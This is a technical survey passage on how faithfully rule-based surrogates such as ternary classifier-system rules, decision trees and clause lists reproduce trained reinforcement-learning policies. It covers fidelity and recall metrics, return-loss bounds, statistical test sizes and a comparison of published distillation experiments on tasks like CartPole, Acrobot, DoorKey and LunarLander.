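A universal-approximation theorem is a proof that a type of model can approximate any function in some broad class as closely as desired. For ternary rules and policies on n bits, this is trivially true, because a list of 2ⁿ fully specified rules, one for each state, can match any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Such a theorem doesn't show how many rules a particular policy needs.

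Shiraishi, Ishibuchi and Nakata (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators*, give what they believe is the first such proof for a classifier system with continuous inputs, and their system also needs fewer rules. XCSF can need on the order of mⁿ rules for n inputs if each input needs m subdivisions. The new system relies on a theorem of Kolmogorov and Arnold, under which any continuous function of n inputs can be written as

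f(x) = Σ Φ_q( Σ ψ_q,p(x_p) )

The inner sum runs over the n inputs and the outer sum over 2n + 1 terms. Each Φ and ψ takes a single number, so a small set of interval rules can approximate it. With m rules in each set, the total is 2mn² + 3mn + m. For six inputs and m = 10, that is 910 rules, compared with a million cells in the full grid.

The value of m is the weak point in this comparison, because the one-dimensional functions can be much more irregular than f itself and the theorem doesn't limit how many rules they need. As Shiraishi and colleagues stress, the theorem also shows only that suitable rules exist, not that training will find them. In their experiments, the system was competitive with XCSF in many settings while using between 2% and 40% as many parameters.

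Its rules would be awkward for an auditor anyway. With six inputs there are 91 sets of rules, and each prediction uses all of them. A typical rule gives the amount to add to an intermediate sum when one input lies in a certain range, so a reader can't infer anything about the action from it without knowing all the other parts. Shiraishi and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is easier to interpret than XCSF.

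### What could keep real policies within reach

The number of rules stays manageable if few inputs matter. If a network reads 40 bits but its choice depends on only eight of them, 2⁸ = 256 rules are always enough. The bits that matter can also differ between states. All 70 bits of the 70-bit multiplexer matter in some state, but each decision depends on only seven, so 128 rules are enough. Shiraishi and colleagues note that real data often vary along only a few effective dimensions, and that the worst case is a function that depends jointly on every input and varies on a fine scale throughout. But a trained network rarely ignores an input completely. Small leftover weights can move its decision boundaries slightly, so a short list of rules may only be a close approximation.

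A summary also needs fewer rules when large regions share a single action. In Garrido-Merchán's bound, the error is proportional to the area of the boundary, so a network with a few smooth boundaries needs fewer bands than one whose actions alternate in small patches. States that never occur also reduce the number of rules needed, because the rules don't have to be right there. With thermometer coding, for example, only eight of the 128 possible seven-bit strings are valid, so a condition can be much wider than if every string counted.

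The Pong experiment by Bastani and colleagues suggests that real policies can need far fewer rules than the worst case. Their 769-node tree played perfectly with 385 leaves, each equivalent to one rule, whereas dividing each of its seven inputs into ten bands would produce ten million cells. A tree that copied the teacher's every choice, and not just its score, might need many more leaves.

An auditor who accepts some disagreement can remove many rules. In the example with two inputs and ten bands, the boundary splits ten cells almost evenly between the two actions. Assigning every second one of these cells to the other action barely changes the 5% disagreement but reduces the number of rules from 19 to 10. With six inputs, accepting 7.4% disagreement instead of 3.7% removes more than 106,000 rules.

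The reduction in rules is much smaller for a function like majority. On 11 bits, a surrogate that takes the majority of the first nine needs 252 rules, compared with 924 for the exact version, but it agrees with the true majority on only 88% of inputs. With the first seven bits, it needs 70 rules and agrees on 81%. The surrogate's mistakes are all close decisions in which the ignored bits change the result, so an auditor who cares about those decisions would need the missing rules.

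## What does a fidelity score tell us about behaviour?

If a short list of rules agrees with the network on 88% of inputs, the other 12% may be harmless or may ruin every run. That depends on how often those inputs occur, how much harm the wrong action does, and where the robot ends up afterwards, none of which we can learn from a fidelity score alone.

### Which states count

Let d(s) be the weight of state s in the score, with all the weights adding up to 1. Then

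fidelity = Σ d(s) × [surrogate's action in s = teacher's action in s]

summing over all states. The bracket is 1 if the actions match and 0 if they differ. The disagreement rate ε is one minus this sum.

Suppose a robot patrols a loop of ten cells next to a storeroom of 30 cells, and every cell gives a different sensor reading. The network drives the robot round the loop, and would drive it out of the storeroom if it were ever there. The rules choose the same action as the network in all but two cells. In the tenth cell of the loop they send the robot into the storeroom, and in the storeroom's first cell they make it wait.

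| States counted | Matching actions | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 cells equally | 38 of 40 | 95% |
| A 100-step run controlled by the network | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| A 100-step run controlled by the rules | 9 of 100 | 9% |

In the last row, the robot makes one wrong turn and then waits in the storeroom for the rest of the run. Each time step it spends there counts as another disagreement.

The 90% is the relevant score if the rules only explain the network, and the 9% matters more if they will replace it.

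Theoretical results usually use the visitation distribution, which gives later steps less weight:

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s), summing over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, the last two scores in the table become 90.4% and 8.6%. A network that samples its actions also visits different states from a simplified teacher that always takes the most probable action, so Garrido-Merchán reports disagreement rates for both.

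Common actions can also dominate the score. If the network drives forward in 95% of the states it visits, the single rule ###### → drive forward has a fidelity of 95%, but an auditor learns nothing from it about when the robot turns. One remedy is to take the states where the network chooses a given action, calculate the share in which the rules choose it too (the recall), and average this over the actions. The single rule has a recall of 100% for driving forward and 0% for the other three actions, so its average is 25%.

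*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports both fidelity and recall for rules that describe a network driving an underpowered car up a hill. When the rules divided each input into two levels, they matched 87.9% of the recorded actions, but their average recall was only 62.7%. With five levels, both figures were 91.6%, so recall rose by about 29 points while fidelity rose by less than four.

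If the deployed network samples its actions, rules usually cannot score perfectly against its recorded choices. In the earlier near-tie example, the network turned left with probability 0.52 and right with probability 0.46. Two independent draws from that network would agree only 48% of the time, and rules that always output a left turn would match a draw 52% of the time.

Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Staged Semantic Distillation*, allow for this by dividing the surrogate's score by the teacher's agreement with itself. Their teacher was a set of language-model agents trading in a simulated market, and their surrogate was a small neural network. They re-ran the teacher about 20 times on each of 1,998 recorded decisions. With buying and selling weighted equally, the teacher's new decisions matched the recorded ones 93.7% of the time and the surrogate's matched them 91.0% of the time,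 which gives a ratio of 97.1%.

This ratio is easy to misread. A surrogate that always gave the same answer would have scored 53%. When the teacher also had to write a new market analysis before each decision, its agreement with itself fell to 78.6%, which raised the constant surrogate's ratio to 64%. The ratio can exceed 100%, as it would for the rules that always turn left. An auditor should therefore see the raw score and the constant surrogate's score alongside the ratio.

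### From one step to a whole run

Suppose the rules and the network disagree on 1% of steps. If the disagreements are independent, the chance of at least one in a 100-step run is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Disagreements are rarely independent, and with the same average rate, the chance that a run contains at least one could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. If the rules disagree with the neural policy only in a single state that the robot passes exactly once per run, every run has a disagreement. If they disagree at every step of one run in a hundred, perhaps because the robot is carrying an unusual load, only 1% of runs have any.

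The rules and a network with fixed choices control the robot identically until their first disagreement. After that, the number of disagreements can depend heavily on which one is in control. In the patrol example, there are ten disagreements when the network controls the robot and 91 when the rules do.

*State Diversity Matters in Offline Behavior Distillation* (2025) separates errors in the states an expert visits from errors in the surrounding states that a learner reaches after a deviation. In its analysis, the chance of staying in the surrounding states for another step is at most the error rate there. A learner with a 5% error rate in those states would normally return almost at once, but one with a 95% error rate could be away for 20 steps on average. This bound in effect assumes that one correct action is enough to return, which is optimistic for a robot deep inside a storeroom.

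Mistakes can grow roughly with the square of the run's length, as the section on training explained. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen that shows this growth can really happen. A program predicts a sequence one item at a time, and is wrong with probability ε when its input is the correct previous item. When it has to use its own previous answer instead, the expected number of mistakes in T steps can be

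T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, that is about 29 mistakes, compared with one if the program always received the correct item.

Later results show that the growth depends on the kind of task and the training method. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that the amount of expert data a learner needs doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. The proof assumes that total payoffs have a limited range, that the policy class is not too complex, and that the learner trains with log loss, which penalises it for giving the expert's action a low probability. UCS doesn't train with log loss, so the result doesn't cover it. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) finds seemingly harmless continuous-action tasks in which the learner's error when it acts can be exponentially larger, in the length of the run, than its error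 on the expert's data. The practical way to find out how a particular set of rules will perform is to let them control the robot in simulation.

### How much return can disagreements cost?

Garrido-Merchán proves a general limit on how much a given disagreement rate can reduce return when the teacher always takes its most probable action. The proof uses an identity from Kakade and Langford (2002).

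Suppose the teacher controls the first k steps of a run and the rules control the rest. With k = 0, the return is the rules' own, and as k grows it approaches the teacher's. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s if the rules act throughout, and let Q(s, a) be the expected return if action a comes first and the rules act afterwards. (In the section on training, these letters described the teacher's returns.) The difference

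A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

is the advantage of action a. If the teacher acts for one more step before the handover, the expected return changes by γᵏ times the average advantage of the teacher's action, over the states it reaches at step k. Adding these changes for every k gives the performance-difference identity:

teacher's return − rules' return = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s) A(s, teacher's action in s)

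where d is the teacher's visitation distribution. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because d includes a factor of 1 − γ.

Where the rules choose the teacher's action, its advantage is zero, because Q and V then describe the same behaviour. Only the disagreements remain in the sum, and their total weight is ε. If no reward is larger than Rmax in either direction, every return lies between −Rmax/(1 − γ) and Rmax/(1 − γ), so no advantage can exceed 2·Rmax/(1 − γ). Substituting this maximum for every disagreement gives

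lost return ≤ 2·Rmax·ε/(1 − γ)²

With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a disagreement rate of 1%, the bound is 2 × 0.01/0.0001 = 200. Returns in this task lie between −100 and 100, so no loss could exceed 200 anyway. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, the auditor would need a disagreement rate of at most 0.05%, or one state in 2,000.

The disagreement rate alone can't give a better guarantee in this case. Suppose every run starts in a state that the robot never revisits. That state has a weight of 1 − γ, or 0.01, so rules that differ from the teacher only there have a disagreement rate of exactly 1%. If the teacher's first move leads to a reward of 1 at every step and the rules' first move leads to −1 at every step, the returns are 100 and −100.

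A tighter limit has to use what each disagreement costs. Garrido-Merchán's advantage-gap certificate keeps the actual advantages instead of replacing them with the maximum:

difference in return ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s) |A(s, teacher's action in s)|

summing over the states where the rules and the teacher disagree. If the disagreement rate is 1% but the teacher's action is only 0.1 better each time, the certificate is 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1, compared with 200 for the general bound.

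He calculated both the general bound and the certificate for the puzzle with a key and a locked door, using 15 fully trained teachers. The certificate was tighter by a median factor of about 13,700. At the typical disagreement rate of about 5%, the general bound was 994 and the certificate was 0.073.

These cases were favourable because the rules did at least as well as the simplified teacher in every state where they disagreed. All the advantages therefore had the same sign, the certificate equalled the actual difference in return, and the 0.073 was a gain for the rules. With teachers whose training he had cut short, the disagreement rate was about 29%. The certificate was then 0.74, about twice the actual difference of 0.37, and the general bound was 5,780.

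To calculate the certificate, an auditor needs a complete model of the environment and the value of the rules' policy in every reachable state. With these, the auditor can also calculate both returns exactly and doesn't need a bound. The certificate is more useful as a breakdown, because each term in the sum is the return lost by disagreeing in one state. An auditor could use it to find the few disagreements that account for most of the difference in return.

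In larger tasks, we can only estimate how much worse the surrogate's action is than the teacher's. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) uses the teacher's critic, a network that estimates the value of each action. The surrogate divides the states into regions, each with a simple linear policy, and the method adds regions where the critic gives the surrogate's actions the lowest values. But it doesn't subtract the value of the teacher's action, so a state in which every action is bad could get a new region even if the surrogate makes no mistake there.

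### Equal return, different behaviour

Different policies can earn the same return. Suppose the robot can pass a table on either side to reach its charger, and both routes take the same number of steps. A network that always goes left and rules that always go right earn equal returns, but an auditor who reads the rules will be wrong about where the robot goes. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) reports a test on a simulated power grid in which two surrogates earned almost identical average rewards, though one matched the teacher in 78% of test states and the other in 63%.

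High fidelity doesn't guarantee a similar return either. In the corridor example by Bastani and colleagues, a single wrong action lost the whole prize. The rules must earn the same return as a deterministic teacher if they match its action in every state it visits, but the bound doesn't guarantee equal returns when the score is slightly below 100%.

Return can also miss differences in how a machine moves. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then copied it with a decision tree at most seven levels deep. The network could apply any force between −3 and 3, but the tree could output only the fixed forces at its leaves, at most 128 in all. They added random noise to the network's actions while collecting the training data so that the tree would have examples of recovery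 to learn from.

The reward was 1 for each step that the pole stayed within about 0.21 radians (12 degrees) of vertical, for up to 1,000 steps. The network earned the full 1,000 in every test, and the tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes. But the network held the pole nearly still, while the tree rocked it between two angles, a repeating motion that engineers call a limit cycle. The tree also kept reversing the force, which is known as chattering and could wear out a real machine.

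The tree rocks the pole because its force jumps whenever the pole crosses one of the tree's thresholds, whereas the network's force can change smoothly as the pole approaches vertical. The reward has no penalty for rocking, so the return doesn't reflect this difference. An auditor who ran the tree to see how the network behaves would wrongly conclude that the network rocks the pole.

The study is better evidence that this happens than of how large the effect is. It plots fidelity and chattering but gives no numbers for either. It also puts the rocking at about 0.5 radians either side of vertical, which can't be right, because an episode fails once the tilt exceeds 0.21. Fifty simulated episodes can't prove that the motion stays within limits, although Al-Tamari and Kadour describe the result as mathematical proof that it does.

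Ternary rules would have a similar problem if the designer divided a continuous action into a few levels. Even if the teacher's actions are already discrete, the rules can switch back and forth between two of them when a measurement hovers near the edge of a band.

A simple measure of chattering is the switching rate:

switching rate = steps whose action differs from the previous step's / (T − 1)

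Suppose the network drives forward for 100 steps. One set of rules waits during steps 41 to 50 and drives forward otherwise, while another waits on every tenth step. Both have a fidelity of 90%, and both drive forward on 90 steps and wait on 10. But the first set switches actions twice and the second switches 19 times, so their switching rates are 2% and 19%.

If the rules will only explain the network, the auditor can calculate this from the rules' predictions along the network's own runs. If they will replace the network, the auditor has to put them in control, and should also record how far and how often the machine swings. Extremes matter as well as averages. Dmitruka and Freivalds's decision tree briefly loaded a power line to more than 120% of its limit in an episode that it completed successfully.

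### What a finite test can show

Suppose an auditor tests 3,000 independent states and finds no disagreements. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is ε, the chance of finding none in n independent states is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for ε gives the 95% upper bound:

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses the same formula to bound the rate of side effects that no patient in a small trial has experienced. For n = 3,000, the bound is about 0.1%, close to the rule of thumb 3/n. If the true disagreement rate were higher than that, a test of this size would find at least one disagreement more than 95% of the time.

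A disagreement rate of 0.1% may still be too high for a useful guarantee about return. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the general bound on lost return at that rate is 20, a tenth of the possible range. To lower the bound to 1, the auditor would need to test about 60,000 independent states and find no disagreements.

States from the same run are usually not independent. If the 3,000 states come from 30 runs of 100 steps, it is safer to treat each run as one observation. If none of the 30 runs contains a disagreement, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 9.5% of runs contain one. Niu and colleagues handled a similar problem by grouping their 1,998 decisions by market index and day, which gave 100 groups, and resampling whole groups to estimate the uncertainty.

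The auditor can get independent test states with the right discounted weights by starting a new run for each one. After every state, including the first, the run stops with probability 1 − γ, and the auditor keeps only the last state. With γ = 0.99, each test state takes about 100 simulation steps, so 3,000 test states take about 300,000 steps.

The bound applies only to the distribution that the auditor sampled, and only if nobody used the test states to choose or adjust the rules. It also does not rule out a rare trigger that the sample missed. For a robot that takes 10,000 steps a day, even a disagreement rate of 0.1% would mean about ten disagreements a day.

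## How faithful have rule-based surrogates been in experiments?

### The direct evidence

There seems to be no published experiment that trained XCS, UCS or a close relative on a frozen neural policy and reported how often the two chose the same action. In *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules*, Araballi, Khan and Mohan (2026) write that extensions such as XCSF have not been widely adopted for explaining modern deep policies. The closest work in the survey by Schönberner and colleagues is Exanna.

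*Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) describes Exanna, a simulated society of 200 agents that move between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital, and decide whether to wear a mask. When two agents meet, one gives the other a reason for its choice, drawn from XCS rules such as "no infection risk, with a colleague → no mask". A rule can leave out any factor, much as a ternary rule can have a wildcard for it.

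After the program chooses an action, it collects the matching rules with that action, combines their conditions, and removes private facts unrelated to what either agent values. The observer adds the remaining facts to its own beliefs and works out what it would have done. If it would have chosen the same action, it accepts those facts as the reason.

A reason that observers accept can still misstate why the agent acted. XCS keeps accurate rules for bad actions, so the program may find a matching rule for whatever the agent did, even one that predicts a poor payoff. Removing private facts can also remove the fact that decided the choice, such as a dislike of masks. Observers accepted 60% of the reasons in Exanna, compared with 58% when agents shared everything they knew or shared their rules unedited. These percentages measure how often the observer would have acted the same way, not whether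 the reasons correctly explain the agent's choices.

It is unclear whether Exanna has a teacher. Schönberner and colleagues describe one learner that acts and an XCS that explains. But Tzeng and colleagues choose actions with a "rule-value function", and their appendix describes XCS choosing actions itself. If the same rules both choose and explain actions, there is no second model for them to copy, and there is no neural policy under either reading.

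### What the related experiments measured

All the available measurements therefore come from other kinds of surrogate. Coppens and colleagues mined ordered rules from a network that plays a Mario game. Garrido-Merchán fitted ordered lists of logical clauses to networks for several tasks. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used rules with slanted boundaries, and Araballi and colleagues used fuzzy rules. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé divided the states into regions and gave each region its own linear formula (*Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, 2025).

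| Study | Task | Size of surrogate | Fidelity | Return: surrogate / teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coppens and colleagues | Mario, first pass | 10 rules | not reported | much lower |
| Coppens and colleagues | Mario, refined | not reported | not reported | similar |
| Garrido-Merchán | Key and door | 6 clauses | 95% | 0.81 / 0.74 |
| Garrido-Merchán | DoorKey, 8 × 8 grid | 9 clauses | 91% | 0.950 / 0.966 |
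| Garrido-Merchán | CartPole, 2 bands | 9 clauses | about 90% | 210 / 490 |
| Garrido-Merchán | CartPole, 12 bands | about 120 clauses | over 95% | 480 / 490 |
| Garrido-Merchán | LunarLander, 12 bands | about 300 clauses | about 78% | 155 / 221 |
| Araballi and colleagues | LunarLander, continuous thrust | 4 fuzzy rules | 98% | not reported |
| Araballi and colleagues | LunarLander, continuous thrust | 16 fuzzy rules | 81% | not reported |
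| Lopez-Miguel and colleagues | Mountain Car | 2 slanted rules | squared error only | equal |
| Deproost and colleagues | Mountain Car | 32 regions | not reported | 93.53 / 93.48 |
| Deproost and colleagues | SimpleGoal | 13 regions | not reported | 12.7 / 16.6 |

Most of these rows can't be compared. The two LunarLander studies, for example, used different teachers and different kinds of action. Only Garrido-Merchán reports both fidelity and return for the same rules. The percentages come from states the teacher visited, so they don't show how well the rules predict the network elsewhere. In the last two rows, each size is for one surrogate the researchers chose to display, while the returns are averages over 40 surrogates for Mountain Car and 85 for SimpleGoal.

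### Rules built from thresholds

The clauses in Garrido-Merchán's control experiments are the closest to ternary rules. They test whether a measurement is at least some threshold, and each test is one bit of a thermometer code. The main difference is that his clauses form an ordered list, so the first match decides the action without a vote.

One of his lists is short enough to rewrite in full as ternary conditions. It is for Acrobot, a task in which a motor at the middle joint of a hanging two-link arm has to swing the tip up to a certain height, with one point deducted per step. The network receives six measurements, and dividing each into two bands gives six bits and 64 possible readings, the same number as for the six-sensor robot. In the table below, the first four bits describe the two links' angles (a cosine and a sine for each), and the last two describe how fast the links are turning.

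| Order | Condition | Torque | Readings matched | Readings decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ####01 | positive | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | ####10 | negative | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 00#### | negative | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | ##10## | positive | 16 | 6 |
| 5 | 1###0# | negative | 16 | 6 |
| 6 | 0##1## | negative | 16 | 4 |
| 7 | #1##1# | positive | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | #1#### | zero | 32 | 1 |
| 9 | ##1### | negative | 32 | 1 |
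| 10 | ###### | positive | 64 | 2 |

The eighth rule applies only to 010000. Its condition matches 32 readings, half of all situations, but earlier rules decide the other 31. The rules in an LCS population have no order, so each exception has to appear in a condition or be settled by the vote. If every rule must be right wherever it matches, reproducing this list takes at least 15 ternary rules. Lists with two bands averaged −87.2 on Acrobot, compared with −84.3 for the teachers.

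The same coarseness worked badly on CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright and earns one point per step, up to 500. The network receives four measurements, so two bands give four bits and 16 possible readings, and a list of nine clauses isn't much shorter than the full table. Like a textbook controller, the list pushes the cart towards the side the pole is tipping to. It agreed with the network in about 90% of states but kept the pole up for only about 210 steps. The bits probably caused more of this shortfall than the rules did, because the network can choose different actions in states that share a reading. Using three bands and 34 clauses raised the return to 473.

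LunarLander was harder still. The network receives eight measurements and chooses among four engine actions to land a craft softly. When Garrido-Merchán trained lists only on the network's own runs, the craft crashed at every resolution, with returns between −467 and −240, even though finer bands increased agreement on the states in those runs. With DAgger, which adds states from the surrogate's runs, the return reached 155. But even a list of about 300 clauses disagreed with the network in roughly 22% of the states the network visits, far too many for an auditor to rely on the list to learn how the network lands.

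Garrido-Merchán also trained ordinary decision trees and a version of VIPER, and compared returns averaged over six resolutions from 2 to 12 bands. On CartPole, the list did not beat the trees in any of the 15 repetitions. It typically earned 78.5 points less than the ordinary tree and 76.2 less than VIPER's. The gap must be much smaller at 12 bands, where the list earns about 480 of a possible 500 points. He considers the Acrobot gaps of 15.0 and 14.0 points close to a tie, but the list lost in all 15 repetitions there too.

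He attributes the deficit to the list format, since a tree can use one split for many leaves and a list has to repeat the test in every clause. Moving the thresholds to where a tree would put them didn't close the gap on average. Rules over the same thresholds can always match a tree, because each leaf is equivalent to one rule, but they may need longer conditions than a greedy search will find. No rule in the Acrobot list has more than two tests. The evolutionary search in UCS might find longer conditions, but no published result shows whether it would.

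The experiment also included an unordered rule set in the style of Coppens and colleagues, which comes closest to how an LCS chooses actions. All matching rules vote, the majority wins, and a default action settles ties and covers states that no rule matches. This rule set typically scored 59 points lower than the ordered list on CartPole and 63 lower on Acrobot. The result is weak evidence against classifier systems, because the voting sets were smaller than the lists and every rule had an equal vote, whereas UCS would give reliable rules more weight.

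### When the features do much of the work

DoorKey is a grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a locked door and reach a goal in the next room. Garrido-Merchán trained 15 networks on an 8 × 8 grid, fitted surrogates to the networks' actions on that grid, and tested both networks and surrogates on two other grid sizes without retraining. Some surrogates could use relational features, such as whether the agent is facing the key, while others had only the row and column of each object.

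| Policy | Clauses or leaves | Fidelity, 8 × 8 | Return, 6 × 6 | Return, 8 × 8 | Return, 16 × 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | – | – | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
| Clause list, relational | 9 | 91% | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| Ordinary tree, relational | 17 | about 99% | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| VIPER tree, relational | 14 | about 99% | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| Ordinary tree, coordinates | 359 | not reported | 0 | 0.612 | 0 |
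| VIPER tree, coordinates | 387 | not reported | 0 | 0.505 | 0 |

The coordinate trees failed completely on the new sizes because a test such as "the agent's column is at least 5" refers to a different situation when the grid's size changes. The relational trees did as well as the clause list, so the improvement came from the relational features rather than the logical notation. This is encouraging for ternary rules because each leaf of a tree becomes one such rule if the designer codes the relational features as bits. On the original grid, 14 to 17 of these rules would agree with the network in about 99% of the states.

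However, one of these features contains much of the policy. For the clause list, a separate program finds the shortest route to the key, door or goal and supplies the next move. The clause "otherwise go towards the key" is short because that program does the navigation. A ternary rule has a fixed action, so replacing this clause would take up to three rules, one each for turning left, turning right and moving forward.

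Garrido-Merchán concludes that fidelity on the training grid is the wrong measure for this task, since the clause list had the lowest fidelity of the relational surrogates but transferred just as well. That is reasonable if the rules will replace the network. For an auditor, however, it matters that the list chooses a different action from the network in about 9% of states. The list's return on the 16 × 16 grid shows that it can solve that grid, but is not evidence that the network moves the same way there.

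A first summary may contain very little, as the Mario experiment by Coppens and colleagues shows. The network received 2,400 bits indicating which of 24 things occupied each square of a 10 × 10 area around Mario. The researchers recorded 50 runs and mined rules about the squares ahead of him. Under one rule, Mario moves right if there is a brick in one square and a red coin in another. Written as a ternary condition on the original bits, this rule would have two 1s and 2,398 wildcards.

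The first pass produced ten simple, ordered rules. Seven have the action "jump" and three have "right", and the ninth is redundant because the tenth makes Mario jump anyway. Played as a policy, they jump too much to finish the level. The researchers therefore ran the network again, noted which rule had applied wherever the rules disagreed with it, and mined more specific rules to correct those cases. The refined rules earned about as much as the network over 50 runs. One of them has seven conditions, four of which specify what must not be in a square. The refined set is larger than the first, but the paper doesn't report its size or how often its rules agreed with the network.

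### Formulas in place of fixed actions

Ternary rules with fixed actions are poorly suited to imitating a network that outputs continuous forces. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues instead give each rule a linear formula for the action. In their Mountain Car example, where a car must rock back and forth to escape a valley, two rules perform as well as the network. The force is 0.8x + 0.4 in one region and 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 in the other, where x is the car's position and v is its velocity.

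The method was tested on nine tasks, the largest with 17 inputs and six outputs, and each surrogate ran for 1,000 episodes. Ordinary decision trees sometimes earned less than 75% of the network's reward, and they were larger in every task except the hardest, Half Cheetah. Cubist, an older method that also puts linear formulas in its rules, came closest but needed more parameters. These comparisons suggest that formulas represent continuous control more compactly than fixed actions do. The results don't give a rate of agreement, because a squared error of 0.01 could come from many tiny differences or a few large ones.

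Araballi and colleagues report percentage agreement for continuous actions, but the figures are hard to interpret. They recorded 5,000 states from a network that lands a craft using two continuous thrusts, grouped the states into clusters, and turned each cluster into a fuzzy rule with its own linear formula. Where rules overlap, the system averages their outputs. With 16 rules, the system matched the network 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a decision tree with 16 leaves. With four rules, it matched 98% of the time, slightly better than a small neural network trained on the same task.

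Two continuous thrusts are almost never exactly equal, but Araballi and colleagues don't state how close they must be to count as a match. A looser tolerance would raise every score. They suggest that four rules did better than 16 because the network has only a few main modes of behaviour and the extra rules fit noise. They also flew the 16-rule surrogate from ten starting positions and found that its paths stayed close to the network's, but they report no returns.

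The printed rules also differ from the rules that run. Each printed example gives a fixed pair of thrusts, but the running rule calculates them from the state. One example has a sideways thrust of −1.74, outside the permitted range of −1 to 1. The paper describes both this thrust and a thrust of +0.71 in another rule as strong corrections to the right, so an auditor who relied on the explanations would be wrong about the direction in at least one case.

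Deproost and colleagues define each region by a single point, and every state belongs to the region whose point is nearest. When a region's formula copies the network badly, the program adds another point. In SimpleGoal, an agent crosses a square to reach a corner while avoiding a pit in the middle. When plotted, the surrogate's movements look much like the network's, but the surrogate errs in several states beside the pit. About 13% of the surrogates' runs had unusually low returns, averaging −8, where the penalty for falling into the pit is 10.

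On Mountain Car, the surrogates earned slightly more than the network on average, but the plot of the best one shows a much smaller region of backward force than the network's, and a sharper border between backward and forward force. The researchers concede that the regions are hard to interpret, because a reader can't tell where one ends without knowing the neighbouring points. They recommend that future versions use boundaries along individual inputs, as ternary rules do. In 2026, Deproost and colleagues revised the method to work from stored records of the network's choices and reported that it kept most of the original policies' quality.

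### When the rules are better than the network

Another of Garrido-Merchán's tasks, a puzzle with a key and a locked door, allows an exact comparison because a program can check every reachable state. Reaching the goal adds 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. With fully trained teachers, six clauses achieved the best possible return, about 0.812, in all 15 repetitions.

When the undertrained teachers always took their most probable action, they reached the goal in only about 70% of cases and earned about 0.24 on average. The clause lists fitted to those choices earned about 0.61 before any editing, which made them much better policies than the ones they were supposed to copy.

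The likely reason is that the network's mistakes were irregular. A clause such as "go towards the key" covers many states where the network does that and some where it gets stuck. Describing the stuck states would take extra clauses, each correct in only a few states. A search for short, broad rules therefore tends to drop the mistakes first, although an auditor most needs to see them. UCS also favours broad rules and could have the same problem, but its steep penalty for errors would make it split a broad rule that is wrong too often.

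Editing the rules to raise their return increased their disagreement with the network from 29% to 32%. The edited rules took the robot to the goal every time, and 14 of the 15 rule lists earned the maximum return. (The paper's abstract gives this result for all 15, but its results section gives 0.8108 for the last one.) Someone who read the edited rules as a description of the network would conclude that the robot always succeeds, when the network fails in about three cases out of ten.

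Reading the rules did help find faults in the rules themselves. Garrido-Merchán asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to diagnose three of the unedited lists, and it found that the clause for walking to the key didn't apply next to the door, which left an agent without the key stranded there. Four proposed changes brought all three lists to the best possible return, whereas the automatic search had needed to evaluate 57 to 98 candidates per list. But Garrido-Merchán doesn't report whether the network had the same fault. An auditor who found such a clause would have to test the network in that position to find out.

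### What to expect of ternary rules

A ternary surrogate is most likely to be faithful when the network chooses among a few actions and the bits encode what determines its choice. Judging by the relational trees on DoorKey, a few dozen rules could then agree with the network in 95% to 99% of the states it visits. For control from four to six continuous measurements, about 100 rules and 95% agreement seems a more realistic target. On LunarLander, which has eight measurements, 300 clauses reached only 78% agreement, and ternary rules over the same thresholds would probably need at least as many. Ternary rules would do worse on continuous actions because they can't use the linear formulas that made the fuzzy and slanted rules so short.

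These are estimates of what suitable rules could do, and UCS or XCS might not find such rules. Dividing each of CartPole's four measurements into twelve bands takes 44 thermometer bits, and inputs that long make it harder for XCS to find good starting rules.

One experiment that could settle much of this would train UCS, and XCS with a fixed payoff for matching the teacher, on the same kinds of frozen networks that Garrido-Merchán used for CartPole, Acrobot, DoorKey and the key-and-door puzzle. An ordinary decision tree, a VIPER tree and an ordered clause list would get the same input bits, training states and number of queries to the teacher as UCS and XCS. A single rule that always gives the teacher's most common action would show how much fidelity is possible without using the state at all.

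The comparison has to use rule sets and trees of equal size, counting each tree leaf as one rule. Limits of 10, 30, 100 and 300 rules would cover the range in the published results. The researchers should count the rules that vote, both in the full population and after compaction. They should report fidelity separately on held-out teacher runs, on bit strings that never occurred in training and on the states reached when the rules are in control. They should also report the highest fidelity that the bits allow, the average recall across actions, the coverage and the return.

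The researchers should undertrain half of the teachers so that there are known faults to find. In the key-and-door puzzle, they could list every state from which the network never reaches the goal and count how many of those the rules also fail from. None of the published studies reports this count, which is the most direct test of whether an auditor could detect a bad policy from its surrogate.

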